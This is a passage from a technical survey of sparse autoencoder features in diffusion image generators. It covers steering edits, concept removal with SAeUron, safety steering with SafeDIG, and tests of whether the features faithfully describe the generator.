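This is enough for SDXL Turbo, which runs without classifier-free guidance by default. In guided models, adding the feature to both the prompted and the unprompted pass cancels most of its effect. To see why, suppose that the feature changes the predicted noise by $\delta$ in either pass. Putting this into the guidance formula, with guidance strength $\gamma$, gives:

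| Where the feature goes | Change in the guided prediction | Change if $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Added to both passes | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| Added to the prompted pass only | $\gamma\delta$ | $5\delta$ |
| Added to the prompted pass, subtracted from the unprompted one | $(2\gamma - 1)\delta$ | $9\delta$ |

In the first row, guidance amplifies the prompt's effect but not the feature's. A real network won't respond this neatly, but Surkov and colleagues saw the same order in SDXL with their "tiger texture" feature. Adding it to both passes produced no visible tiger texture, even at twice the strength they used for the other two methods. Adding it only to the prompted pass worked, and adding it there while subtracting it from the unprompted pass worked best.

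### Copying features from one image to another

To measure how precise such edits are, Surkov and colleagues created RIEBench, a benchmark of paired prompts that differ in one respect. In one pair, the original prompt describes a cute bunny with big eyes and the edit prompt describes a pig instead. SDXL Turbo generates an image from each prompt, starting from the same noise, and a segmentation model outlines the two animals. The researchers then average the strength $s_i$ of each feature inside each outline and compute:

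$$\text{score}_i = \frac{s_i^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_i^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{bunny}}}$$

Features more typical of the pig score high, and those more typical of the bunny score low. The generator then makes the bunny image again from its original prompt, while the researchers add the highest-scoring features inside the pig's outline and subtract the lowest-scoring ones inside the bunny's. Ideally, this makes the animal more like a pig and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

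The prompts come from PIEBench, an image-editing benchmark. Surkov and colleagues took 50 examples for each of nine types of edit and discarded those in which an image lacked what its prompt described or the outlines were wrong. This left 296 examples, with between 20 (pose changes) and 47 (style changes) per type. For each edit, they measured the edited image's LPIPS distance from the original and its CLIP similarity to the edit prompt. A good edit combines high similarity with a small distance.

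They compared the SAE features with the blocks' individual neurons and with plain activation steering, which copies the whole update from one image to the other without a dictionary. For eight of the nine types of edit, SAE features gave a higher CLIP similarity than either alternative at the same LPIPS distance. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture. The prompt still includes the object during these edits, and nothing stops the generator from drawing it outside the mask.

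Plain steering was still a strong baseline. Copying more features at strength 1 gets closer to copying the whole update, and copying all of them differs from it only by the SAE's reconstruction error. The SAE's advantage is therefore that it lets a researcher copy only part of the difference between two images.

RIEBench needs a finished image of the pig to choose the features. This makes it a good test of whether the features carry the right information, but a user editing a picture usually doesn't have the finished image to copy from.

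### Finding a feature from a text request

Xu and colleagues address this problem with D-Scope, which chooses a feature given a short text such as "red dress". They generate 10,000 images and find the 64 that activate each feature most strongly. From each of these 64 images, they cut out a patch around the position where the feature is strongest. SigLIP 2, an image-text model similar to CLIP, turns the patches into vectors, and their weighted average represents the feature. They leave out features that are active in fewer than 64 of the 10,000 images.

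SigLIP 2 also turns the request into a vector, and direct retrieval picks the feature whose average is most similar to that vector. But "red dress" may match a feature for dresses better than one for red. Contrastive retrieval avoids this by subtracting the vector for a reference text, here "dress", before searching.

A made-up two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the vector for "dress" is $(1, 0)$ and the one for "red dress" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. In direct retrieval, a dress feature at $(1, 0)$ scores 0.8 and ranks higher than a red feature at $(0, 1)$, which scores 0.6. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" leaves $(-0.2, 0.6)$, or about $(-0.32, 0.95)$ when scaled to length 1. The red feature then ranks first with 0.95, and the dress feature scores −0.32.

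D-Scope adds the chosen direction to the residual stream $h_p$ at each position $p$ inside the object's outline:

$$h'_p = h_p + \rho\, R(t)\, M_p\, \hat u$$

Here $\hat u$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at that denoising step. A strength of $\rho = 0.3$ therefore adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation.

The benchmark has 1,000 cases, made from 100 requested changes in ten scenes each. The changes cover colour, material, pattern, local appearance (such as curly hair) and local state or shape (such as an open umbrella). The prompt leaves the attribute unspecified in half of the scenes and contradicts the requested change in the other half, for example by specifying a green dress when the change is to red.

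For comparison, Xu and colleagues built a "dense" direction for each case. They generated a second image from a prompt that included the requested change, then subtracted the average activation in the original object's region from the average in the new object's region. This method uses an image of the desired result, which D-Scope does not use. They also tried generating the image directly from the new prompt.

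The table gives the gain in SigLIP 2 similarity between the object's region and the request, and the LPIPS change in the rest of the picture. The last row uses contrastive retrieval with the dictionary that had the highest gain:

| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain | SANA-Sprint: change elsewhere | Nitro-1-PixArt: gain | Nitro-1-PixArt: change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 0.038 | 0.393 | 0.036 | 0.290 |
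| Dense direction | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.029 | 0.060 |
| Best single feature | 0.033 | 0.166 | 0.023 | about 0.055 |

The best single features reached 86% of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt. Averaged over all 15 dictionaries for each generator, the shares were 79% and 69%. The best single features from the SANA-Sprint dictionaries also reached 86% on SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled. Colours and patterns were fairly easy to change, and states and shapes were harder.

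Centred TopK had by far the most searchable features, but a centred L1 dictionary gave the highest steering gain on SANA-Sprint. Having very few searchable features did hurt steering, since the three dictionaries with the fewest were also the three weakest for each generator.

### How much of the gain is real?

Xu and colleagues tried ten steering strengths for each case and reported the highest SigLIP 2 gain. Choosing the best of several attempts raises the average gain even if the attempts differ only by noise. With ten independent attempts and normally distributed noise, the best one is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Attempts that differ only in strength are not independent, so the increase is probably smaller here, but it still favours steering.

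The dense direction went through the same selection, but selection can still inflate the percentages. If the true gains were 20 and 30, the share would be 67%. If selection added 5 to each, the share would rise to 25/35, or 71%. The new prompt had only one attempt, which may be why the dense direction slightly beat it on SANA-Sprint. On Nitro-1-PixArt, the best feature reached only about 62% of the new prompt's gain.

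SigLIP 2 also finds the feature, selects its strength and scores the result. If it wrongly associates some texture with the word "wooden", it may choose a feature for that texture and then give high scores to images that show it. This favours the retrieved features over the dense direction, which doesn't come from SigLIP 2. The benchmark's results include neither a random direction nor a second scoring model, either of which would help to show how large these effects are. The published examples do show visible changes, such as a table turning to wood, so the gain is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

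### Why a better edit can disturb more of the picture

Contrastive retrieval gave higher average gains than direct retrieval for every dictionary. On SANA-Sprint, the average gain was 0.031 with contrastive retrieval and 0.022 with direct retrieval. Contrastive retrieval also changed the rest of the picture less than direct retrieval did for 14 of the 15 Nitro-1-PixArt dictionaries, but for only 8 of the 15 SANA-Sprint dictionaries.

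Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because retrieval is based only on what activates a feature. How far an edit spreads depends on how the feature's direction affects later layers, which the patches can't show. The mask limits where D-Scope adds the direction, but attention in the following blocks carries information from those positions to the rest of the image.

The benchmark's rule for choosing the edit strength adds to the problem because it is based only on the gain inside the region. In one "red dress" example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the dress without improving the match with the request. A user could instead choose the weakest strength that makes the edit visible.

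### When the picture has no place for the feature

In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues added features from block 18 to parts of the image. This often produced the effect suggested by the images that most strongly activate the feature, but only if the prompt was already related to it. An anime-style feature worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect with a prompt like "A person". The researchers think that features in later layers have little influence unless they fit the picture that earlier layers have begun to form.

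Adding a feature at all seven denoising steps left visible artefacts, so they add features only at the first five in their examples. Subtracting features sometimes worked, but it removed only small details and required much more complex prompts.

Surkov and colleagues got good results on FLUX.1 by adding a feature's direction to the output of every layer from 18 onwards, not just at the layer where they trained the SAE. This may help because later layers are then less likely to override the change. They demonstrated the method with selected examples, so it isn't clear how often it works or whether it still needs a related prompt.

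We can learn little about this limit from the two benchmarks, because neither measures how well a feature would work in an unrelated image. In D-Scope's cases, the object to be changed is always already in the picture. RIEBench pairs prompts that describe nearly the same scene, and Surkov and colleagues think this is why their up.0.0 features, which depend on a suitable context, did well there.

### Removing a concept

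Developers may want an image generator to stop producing a particular artist's style or a certain kind of object. Retraining it on filtered data takes a lot of compute, and most of the less demanding methods fine-tune its weights. Cywiński and Deja instead designed SAeUron to block the relevant SAE features while the model generates an image.

They worked with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the makers of the UnlearnCanvas benchmark had fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 objects. They trained one SAE for objects and one for styles, on the two cross-attention blocks whose removal most damaged each. For a concept $c$, let $\mu_i(t,c)$ be the average strength of feature $i$ at timestep $t$ in images with the concept, and $\mu_i(t,\neg c)$ the average in images without it. The importance of the feature is:

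$$\text{score}_i(t) = \frac{\mu_i(t,c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,c)} - \frac{\mu_i(t,\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,\neg c)}$$

Dividing by the sums keeps features that are active for many concepts from dominating the ranking. Most features score close to zero. SAeUron selects one feature per timestep for a style and about two on average for an object.

During generation, it changes the strength $s_i$ of a selected feature as follows, where $\mu_i(t)$ is the feature's average over all the validation images and $m$ is a negative number:

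$$s'_i = \begin{cases} m\,\mu_i(t,c)\,s_i & \text{if } s_i > \mu_i(t) \\ s_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this condition, SAeUron reverses the feature where it is strongly active and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. For example, with $m = -1$, an average of 2 on concept images and a current strength of 3, the new strength is −6. SAeUron then adds the SAE's reconstruction error back to the edited activation to preserve the rest of the information, and the generator continues from there. The procedure slows generation by about 10%.

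UnlearnCanvas uses classifiers to measure three things. Removal is how often the classifier fails to recognise the removed concept in images generated from prompts that name it. The other two are how often the classifier still recognises other concepts of the same kind, and how often it still recognises concepts of the other kind, such as styles after an object has been removed.

| Task | Removal | Same kind kept | Other kind kept | Average |
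|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Removing an object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% | 83.7% |

For styles, SAeUron had the highest average of the ten methods compared, but for objects it came second to SalUn, a fine-tuning method that averaged 94.3%. Removing objects also took more tuning. The same setting worked for all styles, but Cywiński and Deja tuned the threshold and multiplier for each object, with multipliers from −1 for waterfalls to −30 for cats. One explanation, offered in *SAEmnesia* (2025), is that unsupervised training can spread a concept over several features, so blocking one or two may not be enough. *SAEmnesia* trains an SAE with concept labels instead.

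Removal counts as successful whenever the classifier fails to recognise the concept, so a damaged image can count as a clean removal. Relying on the classifier also makes the robustness results harder to interpret. When Cywiński and Deja tested prompts designed to bring removed concepts back, styles mostly stayed removed. The removal score for objects fell sharply, but they attribute this largely to the classifier guessing at random when nothing had replaced the missing object. The images hardly became more similar to the object's name.

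Training the SAEs needed no labels, but the prompts covered every object and style that the SAEs were later used to remove. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, removal worked for 99.8% of images in those styles and 51.0% in the others. The classifier also recognised the remaining styles less often after the removal of a style that was left out of training (67.4%) than after the removal of one that was included (99.2%).

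### Later tests of SAeUron

Later papers give different figures for removing objects on the same benchmark:

| Source | Removal | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and Deja | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% | 83.7% |
| *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 82.3% |
| *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) | 77.4% | 95.7% | 95.2% | 89.4% |

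The last row shows weaker removal but much less damage to styles, as one would expect from milder settings. Comparing only the averages would hide this trade-off. The style results are more stable. *Disentangled Sparse Representations* reports an average of 97.5%, close to the original 97.9%. It also reports that retraining SAeUron's object SAE for 40 epochs instead of 5 slightly lowered the average, so short training probably doesn't explain the weaker results on objects.

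Results on other generators vary more. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) applied SAeUron to several diffusion models, and SAeUron's average removal score over four concepts was 42.1% in one case and 97.4% in another.

Xu and colleagues adapted the same rule to SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, using dictionaries trained on ordinary captions instead of the benchmark's styles. The benchmark's style classifier recognised only about 10% of styles in the new generators' images, so they trained new classifiers and used ten styles that these recognised reliably. Among dictionaries that kept at least 90% accuracy on other styles and on objects, the best removed the target style from 53.8% of images on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro-1-PixArt. Applying the rule for a different style removed the target style from only 3.5% and 1.2% of images, so the effect is specific to the chosen feature.

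These rates are about half of SAeUron's original 97%. The generators, dictionaries and classifiers all differ, so we can't attribute the drop to one cause, but the drop is consistent with the weaker results for styles that the SAE had not seen. Success also varied by style. On SANA-Sprint, the method removed mosaics well but barely affected neon lines, while on Nitro-1-PixArt it removed neon lines well but barely affected mosaics.

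Although Cywiński and Deja call their method unlearning, it leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the SAE can still generate the concept. Methods that change the weights may also leave traces of the concept. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) looks for these traces by training SAEs on the original generator and comparing how concept-related features respond before and after erasure.

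### Steering away from unsafe images

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeDIG, a method that is meant to make a generator produce fewer unsafe images, including kinds with little training data. This goal is broader than removing a named style or object.

They start with pairs of prompts, one harmful and one minimally rewritten to be safe, and subtract the harmful prompt's activation from the safe one's. They train the SAE on these differences, so its features describe what separates safe from harmful versions of a scene. To extend it to a new kind of harm, they keep the encoder fixed and retrain only the decoder on a small amount of new data.

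SafeDIG has two ways to change an activation $a$ during generation. "Blend" moves it part of the way towards the SAE's reconstruction $\hat a$. "Repel" moves it away from $\hat a_{\text{harm}}$, a reconstruction that uses only the features associated with harm:

$$\text{Blend: } a' = (1-\beta)\,a + \beta\,\hat a \qquad\qquad \text{Repel: } a' = a - \gamma\,(\hat a_{\text{harm}} - a)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a strength setting unrelated to guidance. A separate routing step selects which of the two operations to use and where in the network to apply it. It ranks the options before any SAE is trained, favouring places where the safe-minus-harmful differences match the meaning of the harm category and where the edit should be stable.

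The researchers trained on six categories of harm, including violence and self-harm, and used sexual content as the new category. They generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as unsafe if either of two automatic classifiers flagged it. They also adapted SAeUron to both generators for comparison. These are the results over all seven categories:

| Generator | Method | Unsafe images | Prompts with at least one unsafe image in ten |
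|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | None | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | SAeUron, adapted | 21.0% | 57.3% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | SafeDIG | 11.5% | 38.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | None | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SAeUron, adapted | 39.6% | 84.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SafeDIG | 25.7% | 55.4% |

SafeDIG roughly halved the share of unsafe images, and it did about as well on the new category, where the share fell from 16.5% to 8.0% on FLUX.1 Dev. But as the last column shows, more than a third of the prompts on FLUX.1 Dev and more than half on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still produced at least one unsafe image in ten attempts. The adapted SAeUron lowered the share of unsafe images slightly but raised the share of prompts that produced any. This is a hard test for SAeUron, which was built to remove specific concepts from a U-Net.

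Where SafeDIG intervened made a large difference. Xue and colleagues compared three places in FLUX.1 Dev, each with a decoder adapted to the new category:

| Place | Unsafe images, all categories | Change in image statistics (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 20.5% | 1.4 |
| Double-stream blocks | 18.9% | 6.4 |
| Single-stream blocks | 24.4% | 11.9 |

Edits in the double-stream blocks, where text and image information first mix, produced the safest images and resisted adversarial prompts best. Edits in the later single-stream blocks changed the images most but barely improved safety overall. Xue and colleagues think harmful content is by then too entangled with visual detail to separate. The double-stream result is still well short of the full method's 11.5%, so more than half of SafeDIG's improvement on FLUX.1 Dev seems to require the routing step as well as the SAE features.

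## Do the features describe the generator faithfully?

Steering shows that adding a direction changes the image, but not that the generator relies on that direction when nobody intervenes. A feature is readable if people can see what the images that activate it most have in common, steerable if adding it changes the image as expected, and a real component if the generator itself computes with it. Many features in image generators are readable and steerable. There is much less evidence that they are real components, and researchers have run most of the relevant tests only on language models.

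### Readable and steerable, but not a component

A feature can mislead us about how the generator represents an image. Suppose a generator stores orange fur along the direction (1, 0) and stripes along (0, 1), and its later layers use the two values separately. If most striped animals in the training data are tigers, an SAE with a tight limit on active features may learn the single direction (0.71, 0.71). Its top images would all show tigers. Adding this direction to a plain cat's activations at strength 1.41 would give (1, 1), an orange striped cat.

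The tiger feature is readable and steerable, but the generator has no tiger component, only one for colour and one for stripes. For a zebra at (0, 1), the feature scores 0.71, so an SAE with only this feature wrongly reconstructs the zebra as (0.5, 0.5), a half-orange animal with faint stripes.

Readable features aren't always steerable either. Surkov and colleagues looked at the nine most active features in each block of SDXL Turbo for a prompt about a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Switching off features in down.2.1 removed or changed what their heat maps covered, such as the background lights. In up.0.0, three of the nine features lacked the expected effect, including readable ones for pavilions and the right-hand part of the image. In mid.0, eight of the nine were readable, but most interventions had very subtle effects. A weak effect doesn't prove that a feature is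 unused, because the generator may use it only in combination with others, or later layers may compensate for its removal.

### Running the generator on reconstructions

A stricter test is to replace a block's update $\Delta h$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\Delta h'$. If the features captured everything the block contributes, the picture would stay the same. Surkov and colleagues tried this on 100 prompts, with one-step generation. The table shows their results for $k = 10$ and 5,120 features, next to the change they measured on 20 prompts when they removed the block altogether:

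| Block | Explained variance | LPIPS, block reconstructed | LPIPS, block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 73.7% | 0.258 | 0.512 |
| mid.0 | 58.8% | 0.163 | 0.345 |
| up.0.0 | 64.2% | 0.162 | 0.395 |
| up.0.1 | 67.1% | 0.145 | 0.521 |

In down.2.1, the reconstruction changes the image about half as much as deleting the block does, and even in up.0.1 the figure is 28%, though they call these deviations minor. The SAEs keep much of what the blocks do but also lose a good deal of it.

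Explained variance does not reliably predict this damage. The damage is greatest in down.2.1, the block with the most explained variance, probably because the composition of the whole image depends on it. In that block, a dictionary of only 640 features with $k = 20$ explained less variance (69.9%) than the larger dictionary in the table but also did less damage, shifting images by 0.229. The same happened in up.0.0 and up.0.1. The extra active features apparently preserved information that accounts for little variance but affects the generator's output.

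Surkov and colleagues report this damage for $k$ of 5, 10 and 20, but not for the SAEs with $k = 160$ that they used for editing. Damage fell as $k$ rose, so it is probably smaller at $k = 160$, but the description then has 16 times as many active features as at $k = 10$.

Their edits avoid this damage because they add directions to the original update. With $e = \Delta h - \Delta h'$ for the error, the edited update is:

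$$\Delta h + \alpha f = \Delta h' + e + \alpha f$$

The formula keeps the whole error $e$, which is sensible for editing but leaves out the hard part of testing the dictionary. The formula works for any vector $f$, whether or not it comes from an SAE. And $e$, which holds between 26% and 41% of the variance in these blocks, may contain some of the components the generator uses.

### Would another training run find the same features?

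If SAE features were the generator's real components, two training runs on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models by training pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They then used an algorithm to match features across each pair to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were matched to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

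In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 features. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and had an explanation score of 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10.

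Overlap fell with wider dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. TopK, the usual choice for image generators, was less stable than a ReLU with an L1 penalty.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears across runs. Using only decoder vectors, they found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Many appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

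Together, the unstable features spanned much the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. But each run divided that region up differently, much as two sets of axes can describe the same plane. In this case, the region is a property of the model, while the individual features depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief tuning, it explained nearly as much variance as a normal dictionary.

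No one appears to have run a comparable seed test for image generators. Xu and colleagues trained each of their 150 dictionaries from a single seed, so we don't know whether retraining with a different seed would produce the "evil" feature in down.2.1 again or spread the same property over several features.

### Readable features from untrained networks

Another check is to remove the network's training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations. A language model wrote an explanation for each sampled feature, then used the explanation to try to tell correctly highlighted text from incorrectly highlighted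 text.

In many settings the randomised models scored close to the trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a fresh random vector in place of each word, and the score fell to near chance. The randomised models probably scored high because text is already sparse, since most words are absent from any one sentence, and a random network preserves much of this structure.

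But in trained models the features became less tied to single words in later layers, whereas in randomised models they mostly continued to respond to one word or a few. A good explanation score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the network learned, though a feature for an abstract concept in a late layer is better evidence of learning than one for a particular word.

In image models, the equivalent of a single-word feature might be a feature for a colour or simple texture, since a random network can pass these on from its input. If so, the random-network control matters more for colour and texture features in up.0.1 than for object features in down.2.1. This is a guess, because the published results cover only language models.

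Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, another kept its encoder fixed, and a "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move only as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAEs came close to normal ones:

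| Measure | Normal SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability, automatic score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are awkward, but soft-frozen directions are not really random, because the restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction learned from data, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02.

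Korznikov and colleagues suspect that normal SAEs also stay close to their random initial values. This would fit with the fact that one of the three style features Tinaz and colleagues used had the same index number in separately trained dictionaries.

The same study tested SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. So TopK's poorer stability across seeds doesn't make it the worse choice overall. The explained variance in the SDXL Turbo blocks is in a similar range, and is an equally poor measure of how many of the generator's components the dictionary has found.

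### General features with gaps

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes how an SAE can learn a general feature that fails to activate on particular cases. Suppose an image generator has perpendicular directions $a$ for "animal" and $t$ for "tiger", each of length 1. Every tiger is an animal, so a tiger patch has the activation $a + t$. A dictionary with $a$ and $t$ needs both features at strength 1 to represent that patch, a total of 2. A dictionary with $a$ and the merged direction $(a+t)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only the merged feature for that patch, at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every animal perfectly, because $t$ never occurs without $a$.

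Merging "animal" into the "tiger" feature lowers the L1 penalty, or frees a slot under TopK, but the "animal" feature then no longer activates on tigers. This is called feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one.

Chanin and colleagues found real cases of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to track words starting with S but was inactive on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction contained a component for starting with S. When they removed this component, the feature no longer affected the model's answer about the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

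In image generators, absorption could partly explain why down.2.1 features were inactive on 40% of the images that should have activated them. It would also make removal incomplete for methods that act only where a feature is active, such as SAeUron. If SAeUron blocked the "animal" feature in the example, it would miss every tiger. Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption only in language models, though *TA-SAE* measured the related problem of features that change meaning during denoising.

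### What does a label describe?

An automatic label can be wrong even if the feature is sound. The top images for a feature usually share several properties, and the labelling model has to pick one. In Surkov and colleagues' down.2.1 dictionary, GPT-4o labelled feature 4 as rustic or natural wooden surfaces. Two of its strongly activating images came from prompts for a whiskey bottle and for roses and hearts, each on a wooden table, so the feature could stand for wood, the colour brown or a tabletop with something on it. Feature 2 has the label "Architectural Landmarks and Monumental Buildings", but both example prompts listed for it describe the Taj Mahal, so white marble or domes would also fit.

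The inactive images given to GPT-4o for comparison were unrelated to the feature, so they don't settle whether it represents, for example, wood or the color brown. An image of a brown metal table would help to separate the two.

Even the empty-prompt images, which matched the down.2.1 labels well on average, can fail to separate properties that occur together. A feature for brown, grainy texture would also produce images that CLIP matches with "wooden".

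### The argument over steering in language models

Researchers have argued most about whether SAE features are good for steering. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) is a benchmark in which a language model must follow an instruction while working in a given concept, such as baseball. A judge model rates the answer for fluency, how well it follows the instruction and how well it includes the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. SAE steering did worse than simple baselines, and prompting did best.

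According to Xu and colleagues, Arad et al. replied in 2025 that a feature that responds to a concept in the input need not produce it in the output, and that choosing features by their effect on the output improves steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, looked for better feature labels instead. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic, and matched each feature to the tag it predicted best. They then kept the best matches among features with a sufficient effect on the output.

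Features chosen this way steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but less well overall than prompting. Leaving out the filter for output effects made little difference, so the accurate labels seem to account for most of the steering performance.

Part of the gain probably has other causes. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each feature, while Wu et al. used one strength for all. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests these concepts were easier for the model to understand. But easier concepts alone wouldn't explain why steering mostly closed the gap with prompting on the concept rating.

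This is a good answer to the complaint that SAE features steer badly, but it is weaker evidence that the model computes with them. A prompt steers better than any feature, yet it is not a component of the network. The steering comparisons in image generators are also mixed. SAE features did better than neurons on RIEBench, but single features did worse than dense directions in D-Scope.

### Tests that would settle more

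Most of the missing controls for image generators would be straightforward to run:

| Question | Control | Result that would count against the features |
|---|---|---|
| Does the direction matter for steering? | Add random directions of the same length at the same positions, and score the images with a second image-text model | Similar gains |
| Does training the dictionary matter? | Train an SAE with fixed random directions on the same activations | Similar readability and editing scores |
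| Does training the generator matter? | Train an SAE on a generator with randomised weights | Equally readable features of the same kinds |
| Is a feature reproducible? | Train with several seeds and match the features | No counterpart in most runs |
| Is the label right? | Generate brown and blue objects in both wood and metal | A "wood" feature active on brown metal but not on blue wood |
| Does a general feature have gaps? | Compare a "dog" feature with a linear classifier on many breeds | Inactive on breeds that the classifier detects |

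The random directions should be drawn to match how real activations vary. Otherwise they may have little effect because the generator's activations hardly ever vary along them. Xu and colleagues' control with the wrong style's feature shows that the choice of feature matters for removal, but not that an SAE is the best way to find the right one.

If researchers randomise the U-Net but keep the trained text encoder, an SAE may still find a readable "kitchen" feature. In one-step generation the image input is pure noise, so everything specific to the prompt comes from the text encoder, and the text vectors for kitchens still resemble one another after they are scrambled. Researchers would also need to randomise the text encoder in a separate run and check whether the heat maps still pick out the right part of the picture.

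Even a feature that passes all these tests might not be one the generator uses. To test this more directly, researchers could remove the feature from images where it is active without intervention, then check whether this does more damage than removing a random component of equal length from the same activation. They could also train a classifier to detect the feature's concept in the reconstruction error $e$. If tigers are still easy to detect there, the dictionary has missed part of how the generator represents tigers, even if its tiger feature looks good.

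## What do related methods add to a plain sparse autoencoder?

A plain SAE shows which features are active at one place in a generator, but not how earlier features produced them. Transcoders can trace some of these links, and in FLUX.1 they have led to edits that did not work when only a single feature was changed. Other methods change how researchers build the dictionary. Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA) copies its directions from recorded activations. On a small language model, this takes minutes, while training an SAE takes hours. Supervised methods use labels to tie features to named concepts.

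### Building a dictionary from recorded activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, replaced the trained encoder and decoder with a dictionary of real activations. To describe a new activation, ITDA uses matching pursuit, which picks the dictionary entry that correlates most strongly with the activation, subtracts the part that this entry explains, and repeats on the remainder until it has used the allowed number of entries.

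The same procedure determines what goes into the dictionary. ITDA starts from a small initial set and processes each recorded activation $x$ in turn:

1. Reconstruct $x$ from the current dictionary to get $\hat x$.
2. Compute the error $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$.
3. If the error is above a threshold $\tau$, scale $x$ to length 1 and add it to the dictionary.

A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary, so the designer chooses the acceptable error and the data determine the size.

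For example, suppose the dictionary contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each reconstruction may use only one entry, and $\tau = 5$. The best reconstruction of $(3, 4)$ is $(0, 4)$, with an error of 9, so ITDA adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. If $(4, 3)$ comes next, the new entry reconstructs it as $(2.88, 3.84)$, with an error of 1.96, so ITDA adds nothing. If $(4, 3)$ had come first, ITDA would have added $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead. The order of the data therefore affects which directions the dictionary contains.

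Each dictionary entry comes from a known input, which provides a label without extra work. But the label can be misleading. In a dictionary for the language model Llama 3.1 70B, one entry came from the word "a" but responded most strongly to text about helping students with homework.

Training ITDA on GPT-2 small took 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE on similar hardware. That is 15 to 60 times faster, less than the hundredfold speed-up Leask and colleagues report in general. ITDA is fast because it needs about a million tokens rather than hundreds of millions. But its reconstructions were worse than those of TopK SAEs on the Pythia language models, and much worse than those of existing SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

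On FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues found that ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size. One possible reason is that their SAEs were trained only briefly and still had some dead features, whereas every ITDA entry describes at least the activation it came from. The two methods got similar scores for automatic labels.

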